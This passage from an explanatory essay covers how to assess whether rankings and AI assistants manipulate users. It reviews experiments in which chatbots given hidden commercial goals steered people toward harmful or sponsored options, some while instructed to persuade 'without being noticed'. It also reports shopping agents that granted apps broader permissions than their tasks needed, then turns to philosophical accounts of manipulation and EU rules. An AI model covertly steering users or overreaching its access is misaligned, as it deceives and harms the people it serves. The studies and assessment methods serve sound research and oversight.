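| Caused a temporary shift | 32% | 21% |
| Caused a lasting shift | 32% | 31% |

The delayed survey distinguishes between the last two rows. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on the idea from psychology that people tend to return to their earlier opinions some time after a temporary change. A survey on the ranking's last day would miss any return. The company should also contact people who closed their accounts, because their departure alone could change the average.

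To check whether people had learned something true, the company could show both groups the costs and typical returns of frequent trading and then repeat the question. If the ranked group's figure dropped from 31 to 22 per cent, most of the shift came from mistaken or missing information. If it stayed at 31 per cent, more people in that group may enjoy trading and accept the cost.

The company should also ask users whether they endorse the change, but the timing of the question affects the answer. Bob would reject his conversion beforehand and approve of it afterwards. The company could ask people at sign-up which new habits they would welcome, and ask them again at the end whether they are glad of the change. It could also describe the change to the holdout group, who resemble what the ranked users would have been like without the ranking, and ask whether they would welcome it. A change that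 people welcome in all three cases is easier to defend than one that only the changed users approve of. Endorsement also matters in judging whether the influence respects users' autonomy.

These comparisons can miss harm to a small minority. If a ranking raises the share who want to trade weekly from 20 to 70 per cent among the most susceptible 2 per cent of users, the share among all users rises by only one percentage point. Detecting that rise would take about 25,500 people in each group, but fewer than 20 in each would be enough if the company could identify the susceptible users in advance. The company should therefore decide before the test which types of user to examine separately, such as people who have recently lost money.

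None of this shows whether the software had learned to increase its reward through the change. To test this, the company could train one version of the ranking with rewards for the next response and another with rewards for responses over several months, then compare what they show to similar new users. If the long-term version shows price charts early on despite their lower immediate reward, an assessor should find out why showing them increases later reward. The charts may change what users want, or the reason may be harmless, such as the system learning which users already like charts.

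## Assessing AI assistants that choose for the user

A ranking that puts Fund B first still lets the user scroll down to the other funds. When someone asks an AI assistant "Which fund should I choose?", the answer may name only Fund B and give the reasons for choosing it in the same message. A user who has never heard of Funds A and C then has nothing to compare it with. Some assistants are also agents, which can operate websites and buy things, so a user who delegates the whole decision may see only the receipt.

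An assistant's questions can steer the outcome before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats this as a separate route for commercial influence. If the savings app's assistant asks how much growth a saver hopes for but never mentions fees, its recommendation can fit every answer and still favour the most expensive fund.

### People choosing with a biased assistant

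Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The researchers told one version of the model to help the user. They gave another a secret scoring system that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring system plus a list of manipulation tactics.

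In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the secretly scored model and 28.3 per cent with the helpful one. These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent, which would narrow the gap from 33 points to 26.5. The list of tactics made almost no difference (59.6 per cent), so a hidden goal was enough to produce the effect. Participants were probably easier to sway because they had no money at stake and the products had no brands or reputations to check.

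In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment that was closer to real shopping. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose from a catalogue of 5,495 books, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books in each set of results as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

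| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

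Choosing at random would give a share of 20 per cent. Moving from search to chat added 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while instructing the assistant to persuade added another 34.4. The instruction mattered far more than the conversational format. The warning and labels reduced the share by 5.7 points, which was also not significant.

The chatbots promoted the sponsored books partly by attaching more caveats to the other books and describing them more briefly. Conversations in which they did this more were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. The researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. An assessor should still read what an assistant writes about the options it does not recommend, because everything it writes about the recommended one may be true even when it is steering the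 user.

Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced genuine interest. However, with about 400 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only differences of around 10 percentage points or more. Someone may also value a book at more than $1 but still have preferred a different one. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

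Users can partly protect themselves by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models, and a short request from the user removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Few savers will think to ask, but the savings app could show the fees and risks of all three funds whenever its assistant recommends one.

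These experiments measured what models do when researchers give them a commercial goal, and companies' own assistants may behave differently. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies have begun experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations. Because a company can change its practice at any time, an assessor should save its published rules on advertising and product ranking on the day of the test, and ask for the instructions the assistant was running on. Even those instructions may be incomplete, because a platform could change recommendations by altering the model's internal activity, which the written instructions would not reveal. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling advertisers a chosen strength of recommendation, which the platform would deliver by adjusting the activity of brand-specific neurons.

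### Agents that do the shopping

When an agent shops for someone, the layout of the page acts on software instead of a person. OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025, as Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, note. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings. They then estimated how each feature affected the choices of three models, using the formula

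chance of choosing product j = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where U is a score that adds up the contributions of position, labels, price and other features, and the sum runs over all eight products. A label that adds β to the score multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9 and raises a 10 per cent chance to 24.3 per cent. The table shows what each label does to a product that starts with a 10 per cent chance:

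| Model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they favoured different columns. Telling them to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. Sellers could also gain by using another model to rewrite their product descriptions. A single rewrite raised a product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, although three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the row it chose from most often changed from the bottom to the top, so assessors should repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

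### Whether agents are easier to nudge than people

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight models with people in a game about choosing baskets of hidden prizes. People took one basket 51 per cent of the time normally and 88 per cent when it was the default. Several models took the default every time, while two were close to the human rate. Following the default was a good strategy, and the models that did so earned about as much as people. Suggestions at the start of a round did more harm. People followed 37 per cent of them, the models followed between 62 and 99 per cent, and every model earned less than people did. An assessor should therefore measure how good an agent's choices are as well as how easily nudges change them.

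A larger experiment had more mixed results. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in over 80,000 trials and gave the same pairs to 30 people. A nudge such as "This product is a best seller!" raised people's choice of a product by 9.9 percentage points. Eight models responded more strongly, by up to 37 points, but the other nine responded less than people did. The paper's claim that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure is therefore too strong. Most models did respond much more than people to customer ratings, but choosing the better-rated product is often reasonable.

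When the two products had the same rating and price, the effect of nudges on GPT-5 rose from 13 to 53 points. The researchers did not test people on these pairs, and people might also rely more on a label when little else distinguishes the products. When the researchers added to the instructions that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the effect of nudges almost disappeared. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents without stated preferences relied on star ratings, bestseller badges and low prices.

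Newer models are still susceptible to defaults. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, running on six models, choose one of two products in each of six categories at a mock grocery. With reasoning switched off, agents kept a preselected product about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the same products without a nudge. Since the researchers preselected each product in a pair equally often, these figures imply that agents chose a product about 84 percentage points more often when it was preselected than when the alternative was. That difference is roughly three times the 27-point average for people in the pooled studies of defaults. The comparison is approximate because the agents had no preferences of their own and the products were much alike.

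More reasoning reduced the effect of the default to 86 per cent but slightly increased the effect of a label saying that a product had the highest customer satisfaction, from 96 to 98 per cent. A company that increases its agent's reasoning to help it resist defaults should therefore also test how labels affect it.

Defaults can also affect how much access an agent gives an app. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required granting an app some permission, such as access to a photo. With a neutral screen, GPT-6 Luna granted only the access the task needed in 88 per cent of trials. When the screen preselected broader access, that rate fell to 46 per cent. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent. Both models completed every task when broader access was preselected, so a company that counted only completed tasks would have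 missed the problem.

When broad access was preselected, asking GPT-6 Luna to check its choice restored the correct answer in every trial, but the same check raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct answers to only 38 per cent. A second copy of the smaller model, reviewing the options as plain text without seeing the screen, was a better safeguard. It raised the share to 100 per cent on tasks that needed one permission, but failed on most tasks that needed two.

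### Pages written for machines

Sellers have a reason to write for AI agents as well as people. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) define mecha-nudges as changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. They analysed more than six million listings on the craft marketplace Etsy and measured how well each listing's text predicted whether a model would select it. After ChatGPT's release, the average rose by 0.143 bits from 0.645, where one bit would fully settle a balanced yes-or-no decision. In a separate test with people, the change was about zero.

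A higher score means that the model's decision is easier to predict, and that decision may be a rejection. It is also impossible to tell from the data whether sellers were aiming at agents, since some may have copied successful listings. Rewriting older listings with a language model raised the score by only 0.019 bits, so AI-assisted writing alone is an unlikely explanation. The finding means that an assessor may not be able to tell how a page will affect an agent just by looking at it.

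### A test plan for the three funds

Influence can enter through the assistant's own objective, through the seller's page or through the way the assistant presents its choice to the user. A company could test all three on an assistant that helps savers choose between Funds A, B and C:

1. To test the objective, give the assistant plain descriptions of the funds in random order. Run it with the company's instructions and again with instructions that mention only the saver's interests. If it recommends Fund B in 45 per cent of conversations in the first case and 15 per cent in the second, the company's instructions account for 30 points. Then swap the funds' names while leaving their fees and risks in place. If the recommendation follows the name, the bias may lie in the model itself.
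2. To test the page, keep the instructions fixed and have the agent read versions of the page that differ in one feature, such as the order, a preselected fund, a "Most popular" label or the wording. Run each version with no stated preference and with a clear one, such as "I want the lowest fees."
3. To test the presentation, randomly assign real savers to see the recommended fund alone, the fund with the assistant's reasons, or all three funds side by side. Afterwards, show everyone the full comparison and let them switch for free.

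The first two tests are cheap because they need no human participants. About 300 conversations for each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in recommendations of Fund B from 20 to 30 per cent. The conversations should cover many kinds of saver and many ways of asking.

The company should also test the whole chain, because the effects multiply. Suppose the agent recommends Fund B to 20 per cent of savers when the page is neutral and to 50 per cent when the page preselects it. Suppose also that 80 per cent accept the recommendation when they see only Fund B, 50 per cent accept it when they see all three funds, and nobody buys Fund B without a recommendation. Out of 100 savers, these numbers would buy it:

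| Seller's page | User sees only Fund B | User sees all three funds | Agent buys without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Fund B preselected | 40 | 25 | 50 |

The same preselected box adds 15 buyers when savers see all three funds, 24 when they see only one, and 30 when they delegate the purchase.

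## Judging whether the influence is manipulation or a loss of autonomy

The size of an effect does not settle whether it is manipulation. At one of the nine firms that Choi and colleagues studied, automatic enrolment raised the share of employees contributing to the pension plan in their fourth month by 72 percentage points, and few people would say that the firm manipulated its staff. A ranking that moves only three savers in a hundred towards an expensive fund may still wrong those three. Philosophers disagree about what would make it wrong, and three cases show where their accounts differ:

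- **The pension default.** An employer enrols new staff in a low-cost fund at 3 per cent of pay, tells them by letter and lets them leave by returning a short form.
- **The fee-ranked list.** The savings app orders its three funds for each user by expected fee, under the heading "Funds for you". Each fund's fee appears only on its own page.
- **The engagement feed.** A social network ranks posts by predicted replies, shares and viewing time. Its help pages say so in general terms, but users cannot see why a particular post reached them.

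### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion appeals to someone's judgement and coercion takes away their acceptable options, but both are open, so people know what is happening and can take it into account. People who don't know about an influence act on someone else's reasons while believing the reasons are their own, which is why they feel like puppets when they find out.

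Nobody knows every cause of their own decisions, so this definition can't cover every influence that people are unaware of. For Susser and colleagues, an influence is hidden if it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. The same picture would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print it to turn smokers into drinkers. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness and often target individuals, but manipulation requires neither. Targeting makes a hidden influence more effective and therefore more worrying.

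Susser and colleagues apply this to real companies. A Facebook document that leaked in 2017 described how the company could detect when teenagers felt anxious or useless. They argue that aiming advertisements at those moments would clearly be manipulation, though Facebook denied doing it. They also object to Uber maps that mixed predicted demand with current demand, because these misled drivers. But they accept Uber's messages telling drivers who tried to log off that they were $10 short of earning $330, since drivers could see what the messages were for. They would worry if Uber secretly timed such messages to the days when a driver's bills were due.

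The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people can manipulate others openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, imagines a woman who works in online marketing and has no plans for children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk points out that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. A government could then reduce manipulation by educating customers, without changing what salesmen do.

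Susser and colleagues reply to similar cases that someone who notices a temptation and gives in has acted on bad reasons, and that someone who cannot resist it has been coerced. Neither description fits the woman in Klenk's example very well. Their answer to the point about the salesman is better. They propose assessing manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. An assessor can then object to the salesman's method even if a particular customer doesn't fall for it, without having to prove what each customer believed.

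### Influence that leads people away from ideals

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating people means trying to move them away from these ideals. Iago does this to Othello with insinuations and red herrings, and Satan does it without deceit when he reminds a fasting Christ that he is hungry. Describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulation, because it moves the listener's emotions towards the ideal.

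People disagree about which emotions and facts are appropriate, so Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own view of what is ideal. In his account, just as people lie when they assert something they don't believe, even if it happens to be true, they manipulate when they try to lead someone away from what they themselves consider ideal. He argues that this rule also has the advantage that people can always tell whether they are breaking it.

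On Noggle's account, therefore, sincere people cannot manipulate. The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested the case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion, and Noggle accepted that such a person does not manipulate, though the advertising may be wrong for other reasons. By the same reasoning, a manager at the savings app who sincerely believed that everyone should panic about inflation and buy Fund B could frighten savers into buying it without manipulating them. Other philosophers avoid this conclusion by using ideals that do not depend on the influencer's opinion, but an assessor then has to decide how much fear of inflation is appropriate.

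The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Noggle's newer version of the theory, in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or a choice against the person's better judgement. This version is meant to cover nagging and peer pressure, which need not mislead anyone, but it is unclear whether such pressure always works by getting people to act against their judgement.

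Intentions are also hard to prove. Noggle himself concluded in 1996 that because outsiders can so rarely establish them, society should rely more on people's consciences than on blame or punishment, which is little help to a regulator.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. To apply the definition to a meditation app's reminders, an assessor would ask whether the designers would still have sent them if they had given users no reason to meditate. If the designers would have, because they wanted people to open the app, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's own discussion of this example gives the answers the wrong way round, but his definition is clear.)

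The definition is about the reasons that a method shows people, not whether good reasons exist. Even if Fund B is an excellent choice for a particular saver, a company that puts it first to earn the fee is still careless, because it would have done so even if the fund were a poor choice for that saver.

An assessor can often find evidence of carelessness in a company's records. Suppose staff at the savings app tested ten screens and kept the one that produced the most sales, without checking what savers understood about the funds. The assessor could establish carelessness from the test reports, even if nobody had planned to mislead anyone.

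The obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it makes manipulation extremely common. Parents who get small children to bed by whatever means work, officials who choose a nudge because it is effective, and most sellers would all count as manipulators. Klenk accepts this because he does not use "manipulation" as a criticism and thinks much of it is permissible. His position is consistent, but an assessor who uses his definition needs a separate argument to show that the influence is wrong.

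Many philosophers who use "manipulation" as a critical term still think it can sometimes be justified. On a common view, manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

### Respect for deliberation

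Cass Sunstein, the co-author of *Nudge*, defines manipulation in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Trickery and hidden influence are typical examples, but his definition requires neither. *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, his summary of his 2025 book on manipulation, also includes stirring up emotions and burying key terms in fine print. He has long argued that most nudges are not manipulative. A nutrition label, for example, gives people information to deliberate about.

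In an earlier version of his definition, Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity to deliberate. Susser and colleagues object that what counts as sufficient is a moral question, so the definition depends on the judgement it should support. Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnapping victim. But if the rescuers were right to trick the kidnapper, they presumably engaged his capacity to deliberate as much as they should have, so by this definition the trick was not manipulation. The newer wording has a similar problem because it uses "respect", which is also a moral term.

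Sunstein doubts that anyone can precisely define the ordinary concept of manipulation. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. An assessor can also gather evidence on whether a screen let users deliberate. If many recent buyers switch funds when they choose again with all the fees shown, the original screen probably did not help them think about fees.

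### Whose intention?

Noggle, like Susser and colleagues, holds that manipulation requires an intention, and even Klenk's careless manipulator has to be aiming at something. These accounts are therefore hard to apply when software has learned the influence from data.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, illustrates the problem with Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One evening a social network shows her several photos of friends at parties, followed by an advertisement for concert tickets. She feels dissatisfied with her life and buys two tickets. The software had learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing photos like these. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at the same moment, without knowing her mood, nobody would say that he had manipulated her. Intention therefore seems to matter,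 but it is hard to say whose intention it would be in the network's case.

Graff considers three candidates and rejects them all:

- **The company.** Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have intentions beyond those of its members. Companies also control their public statements carefully, so the statements are poor evidence. Other writers have inferred a manipulative intention from Google's advice to app makers on maximising revenue, but the advice they quote does not say how the apps should influence users.
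- **The staff.** An organisation may be able to foresee a harm that no individual within it could foresee. Every employee could then truthfully deny having intended it.
- **The software.** Whether an algorithm can have intentions is so controversial that critics would be unwise to rest their case on it.

Pepp and colleagues avoid the question by looking at why the influence occurs. They argue that a system's behaviour can be manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in that way. Brandon would have sent his invitation whatever Alice's mood, whereas the network placed the advertisement there because the combination gets clicks. Graff thinks this is an improvement, but objects that nobody can explain many of a neural network's outputs.

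This objection is too pessimistic, since an assessor does not have to explain each output. The company could retrain the software without rewarding it for clicks on advertisements. If the retrained version no longer showed party photos before concert advertisements, the original version probably did so because of the photos' effect on clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering relies on a similar comparison.

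Graff also underestimates how often an investigator can find an intention, because he considers mainly what companies say in public. An investigator might find, for example, that a manager approved the fee ranking after reading that it lowers savers' returns. With AI assistants, the intention may even be written in the instructions. Salvi and colleagues instructed one chatbot to persuade readers without being noticed, and a company that gave its assistant the same instruction could hardly deny intending hidden influence. Graff's argument is strongest where software has learned a harmful pattern that nobody at the company looked for.

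### Graff's alternative

Graff proposes treating wrongful online influence as a kind of negligence. On his "autonomy risk view", an influence is *pro tanto* wrong if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. The influencer need not intend any harm, just as a housing company wrongs its tenants if its negligence causes a building to collapse on them, whatever it intended.

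Graff defines autonomy as being at least part author of one's own life, and he sets two conditions for it. People must be able to act on good reasons for what they do, which is difficult if their feed is full of false news. They must also act, often enough, on reasons that fit their own commitments. Suppose Alice plans to learn French. A concert can be a good reason to go out, but if the network detects her insecurity every evening and shows her an advertisement for another night out, she will never learn French, and she will be living by reasons that are not her own. It makes little difference whether the network caused the insecurity or found it. A notice explaining the advertisement would not solve the problem, because it might help Alice judge whether the concert was a good idea without helping her keep to her plans.

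Other philosophers object that people often fail to act autonomously even without such influence. Graff replies that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that critics don't have to prove a loss in each case. By analogy, exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if no doctor can tell which of them got cancer from it.

The comparison with asbestos also shows a weakness in Graff's argument. Researchers have measured how much asbestos raises cancer rates among people exposed to it, but Graff presents his examples as illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work. He acknowledges that research on social media and self-esteem is inconclusive. The long experiments on feeds do not supply the missing evidence, because they measured political attitudes rather than whether people kept to their plans. Graff also sets no threshold for how likely or how large a loss of autonomy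 must be. He needs one because a company could refrain from almost anything it does, so the judgment in most cases has to depend on the size of the risk.

The savings app could measure this risk. It would ask new savers what they want, such as low fees or steady growth, then randomly give half of them the fee ranking and half an alphabetical list. Suppose that after a year 75 per cent of purchases from the alphabetical list match the buyer's stated plan, compared with 60 per cent from the fee ranking. A company that kept the ranking after seeing this result could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The app should also ask savers whether their plans have changed, because autonomous people revise their plans as they learn.

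### Losses of autonomy without manipulation

The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion on the grounds that manipulation leaves people's options unchanged and distorts how they decide. On this view, if the savings app omits the cheaper Fund D, savers lose an option but nobody has manipulated them. Susser and colleagues point out that the distinction is not always clear, because manipulators often change the options in order to affect the decision. For example, the app's operator might add an overpriced Fund E, which it doesn't expect to sell, to make Fund B look cheap.

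People can also lose autonomy by depending on someone else's goodwill. Suppose the app ranks its funds by suitability but could switch to ranking them by fees without telling anyone. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this kind of power over savers domination, and regard it as a loss of freedom even if nobody ever uses it. An experiment on the current ranking would not detect it. Performative power is a more suitable measure because it covers the arrangements a platform could adopt as well as the one it uses. Dependence also varies with how easily people can leave, so a saver who can move to another app in ten minutes is less dependent than one whose employer pays pension contributions only through this app.

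People may also object to an app's influence because they could not reasonably endorse its terms. The employer might require staff to use the app while the company kept its ranking rule secret and refused to hear complaints. Even if the app did not trick or tempt anyone, this would be objectionable because staff would have to live with a rule they could neither examine nor challenge. Pressing "I agree" would not show that the terms were reasonable, since staff would have no alternative. An assessor should consider whether savers would have good reason to reject the rule if they knew what it was, who gained from it and what else was possible.

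Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish between acting autonomously and having a right to be treated as someone who can act autonomously. A website that sets out to mislead its visitors violates that right even if experienced users see through it. A company that shows that few people fell for a misleading screen has therefore answered only part of the complaint. Bonicalzi and colleagues also worry that recommender systems may reshape people's identities and weaken their knowledge and critical thinking, which could happen even if no single recommendation is manipulative.

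### The case for the company

A company can fairly start its defence by saying that its app has to list the funds in some order, and that any order gives one fund the advantage of first place. Doctors describing an operation also have to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. If deliberately choosing an arrangement were enough to count as manipulation, cafeteria managers and pension providers would be manipulating people too. Critics who accept ordinary nudges therefore need a better objection to a ranking than that it influences people.

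A personalised arrangement may also serve people better than a single default, because savers differ. Sunstein makes a similar case for "choice engines", which use data about a person, and often AI, to suggest suitable options. These could make up for missing information, or for a tendency to ignore future costs, and still leave the person free to choose something else. Bonicalzi and colleagues also argue that filtering out irrelevant options can help people with limited time and attention to pursue their own goals. Someone with a good shortlist may be no less autonomous than someone facing 3,000 funds without any help. Psychologists have found that people's choices always depend partly on context, so there is no uninfluenced self to protect.

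The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the argument from unavoidability with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. Similarly, having to list the funds in some order does not justify ranking them by expected fees. The company could have listed the cheapest fund first, ranked the funds by suitability or shuffled the list.

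This reply does not show that deliberate ordering is always wrong. If Jones had used the crush to push a child clear of the closing doors, nobody would blame him. Whether the push is wrong depends on its purpose, and the same is true of ordering by choice engines. The argument for choice engines supports software that ranks options by what suits the user, so it does not justify ranking them by fees, even if the ranking is personalised. Sunstein warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit people's ignorance and biases.

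Shoppers know that a supermarket is trying to sell them things, but the heading "Funds for you" encourages savers to treat the list as advice. This difference weakens a defence the company might offer, that every shop promotes what earns it the most and that shoppers do not feel manipulated when a supermarket puts expensive cereal at eye level. A large social network has to use some prediction, because an alphabetical list of millions of posts would be useless, so its defence is stronger in that respect. It could, however, predict something other than engagement, such as which posts users would say they were glad to have seen.

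### The verdicts on the three cases

| Account | Pension default | Fee-ranked list | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on what users understand |
| Noggle (1996): leading people away from ideals | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if staff know that the order misdirects savers | Depends on what staff believe |
| Klenk: carelessness about reasons | Manipulation, but perhaps permissible | Manipulation | Manipulation |
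| Sunstein: lack of respect for deliberation | Not manipulation, if leaving is easy | Manipulation | Manipulation where it relies on impulse |
| Graff: predictable risk to autonomy | Low risk | Wrong, if many savers buy against their plans | Probably wrong, but the risk is unmeasured |

Only Klenk's definition makes the pension default manipulative, because the employer chose it for its effect on enrolment and would have chosen it even if the default gave staff no reason to save. The other judgements depend on the details. Madrian and Shea found that some employees took a default fund as investment advice. Those employees are roughly right to trust it if the employer picked the fund for its low cost, but wrong if the fund's provider paid the employer to pick it. In the second case, the default becomes hidden influence, like the cigarette warnings in the example about the alcohol lobby. The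 default could also disrupt an employee's plans, for instance by diverting money meant for paying off a credit card, though the letter and the short form keep that risk low.

All five accounts count against the fee-ranked list if the staff understand what the ranking does. Savers reasonably assume that "Funds for you" means funds that suit them. The staff know that expected fees don't show whether a fund is suitable, and they would have used the order regardless of what reasons it gave savers. Putting the fees on separate pages makes comparison harder, and savers who wanted low costs may end up in the most expensive fund.

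The agreement disappears if the company changes the heading to "Listed by what we expect to earn from you" and shows the fees beside the funds. Susser and colleagues would have no reason to call the influence manipulation, because it is no longer hidden. Sunstein's definition would probably not apply either, because savers could take the company's interest into account. On Klenk's definition, it would still be manipulation if the company kept the order only for its effect on sales. Noggle's verdict would depend on whether the staff still hoped that savers would give the top place more weight than it deserves. Graff's would depend on whether savers still bought against their plans, which the new heading might not prevent. When Salvi and colleagues tested a persuasive chatbot, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly weaken its effect.

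Accounts of manipulation differ most on feeds ranked for engagement. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still becomes more resentful of the media and the left. Klenk considers this manipulation, but it isn't on the account that requires manipulation to be hidden, because she understands what is going on. The feed's influence would count as manipulation on that account too if the ranking also detected her low moods and showed her the angriest posts then, since she could not have known about this.

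On Noggle's account, staff who sincerely think that people should see whatever interests them are not manipulating anyone. They would be manipulating users if they learned that the feed made them angrier than events warranted and kept it that way to hold their attention. Sunstein's definition fits only part of the feed's influence, because only the impulsive kind of viewing in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-part model bypasses deliberation. Graff would point to evenings that users had meant to spend on something else, but someone would have to measure how many evenings users lose this way and compare that with how many they lose with a different feed.

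Dependence is a separate problem in all three cases. The employee can leave the pension plan by filling in a form and the saver can switch to another app, but a user who leaves the social network may lose touch with friends who stay. This gives the network considerable power over its users even if its current ranking is not manipulative by any test.

An assessor of such a feed should therefore state which account of manipulation or autonomy the verdict relies on and which facts it depends on, including what users understood, what staff knew and how easily people could leave. If the company later explains its ranking to users, or learns from its own research that the feed is making them angrier, the assessor will have to judge the case again.

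## Choosing a remedy: legal duties and what has been shown to work

If an assessor concludes that the savings app's fee ranking wrongs its users, the company could reword the heading "Funds for you", offer an alphabetical list, rank by something other than fees, or compensate savers afterwards. Some of these remedies would leave the order of the funds the same. The European Union has rules or proposals covering most of the four remedies. In the United States, a jury has awarded damages over the design of two online services.

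### Bans on manipulative design

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids platforms from running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise seriously hampers free and informed decisions. It singles out three practices, all involving prompts or settings: making one answer more prominent than another, repeating a question the user has already answered, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The general wording could also cover a misleading ranking, such as a list of the most profitable funds under the heading "Funds for you". It is harder to apply to a feed that openly ranks posts by predicted engagement, since philosophers disagree about whether such feeds manipulate people.

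Article 25 also has two gaps. It applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices covered by existing consumer or data-protection law (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An online platform publishes material that its users supply, so Article 25 does not cover an app that sells its own three funds.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission announced on 11 November in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), would close both gaps. Article 10 of the proposal would forbid businesses to run online interfaces in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A blacklist would ban some designs in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) counts ten, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision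 and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. Article 29 would also ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026).

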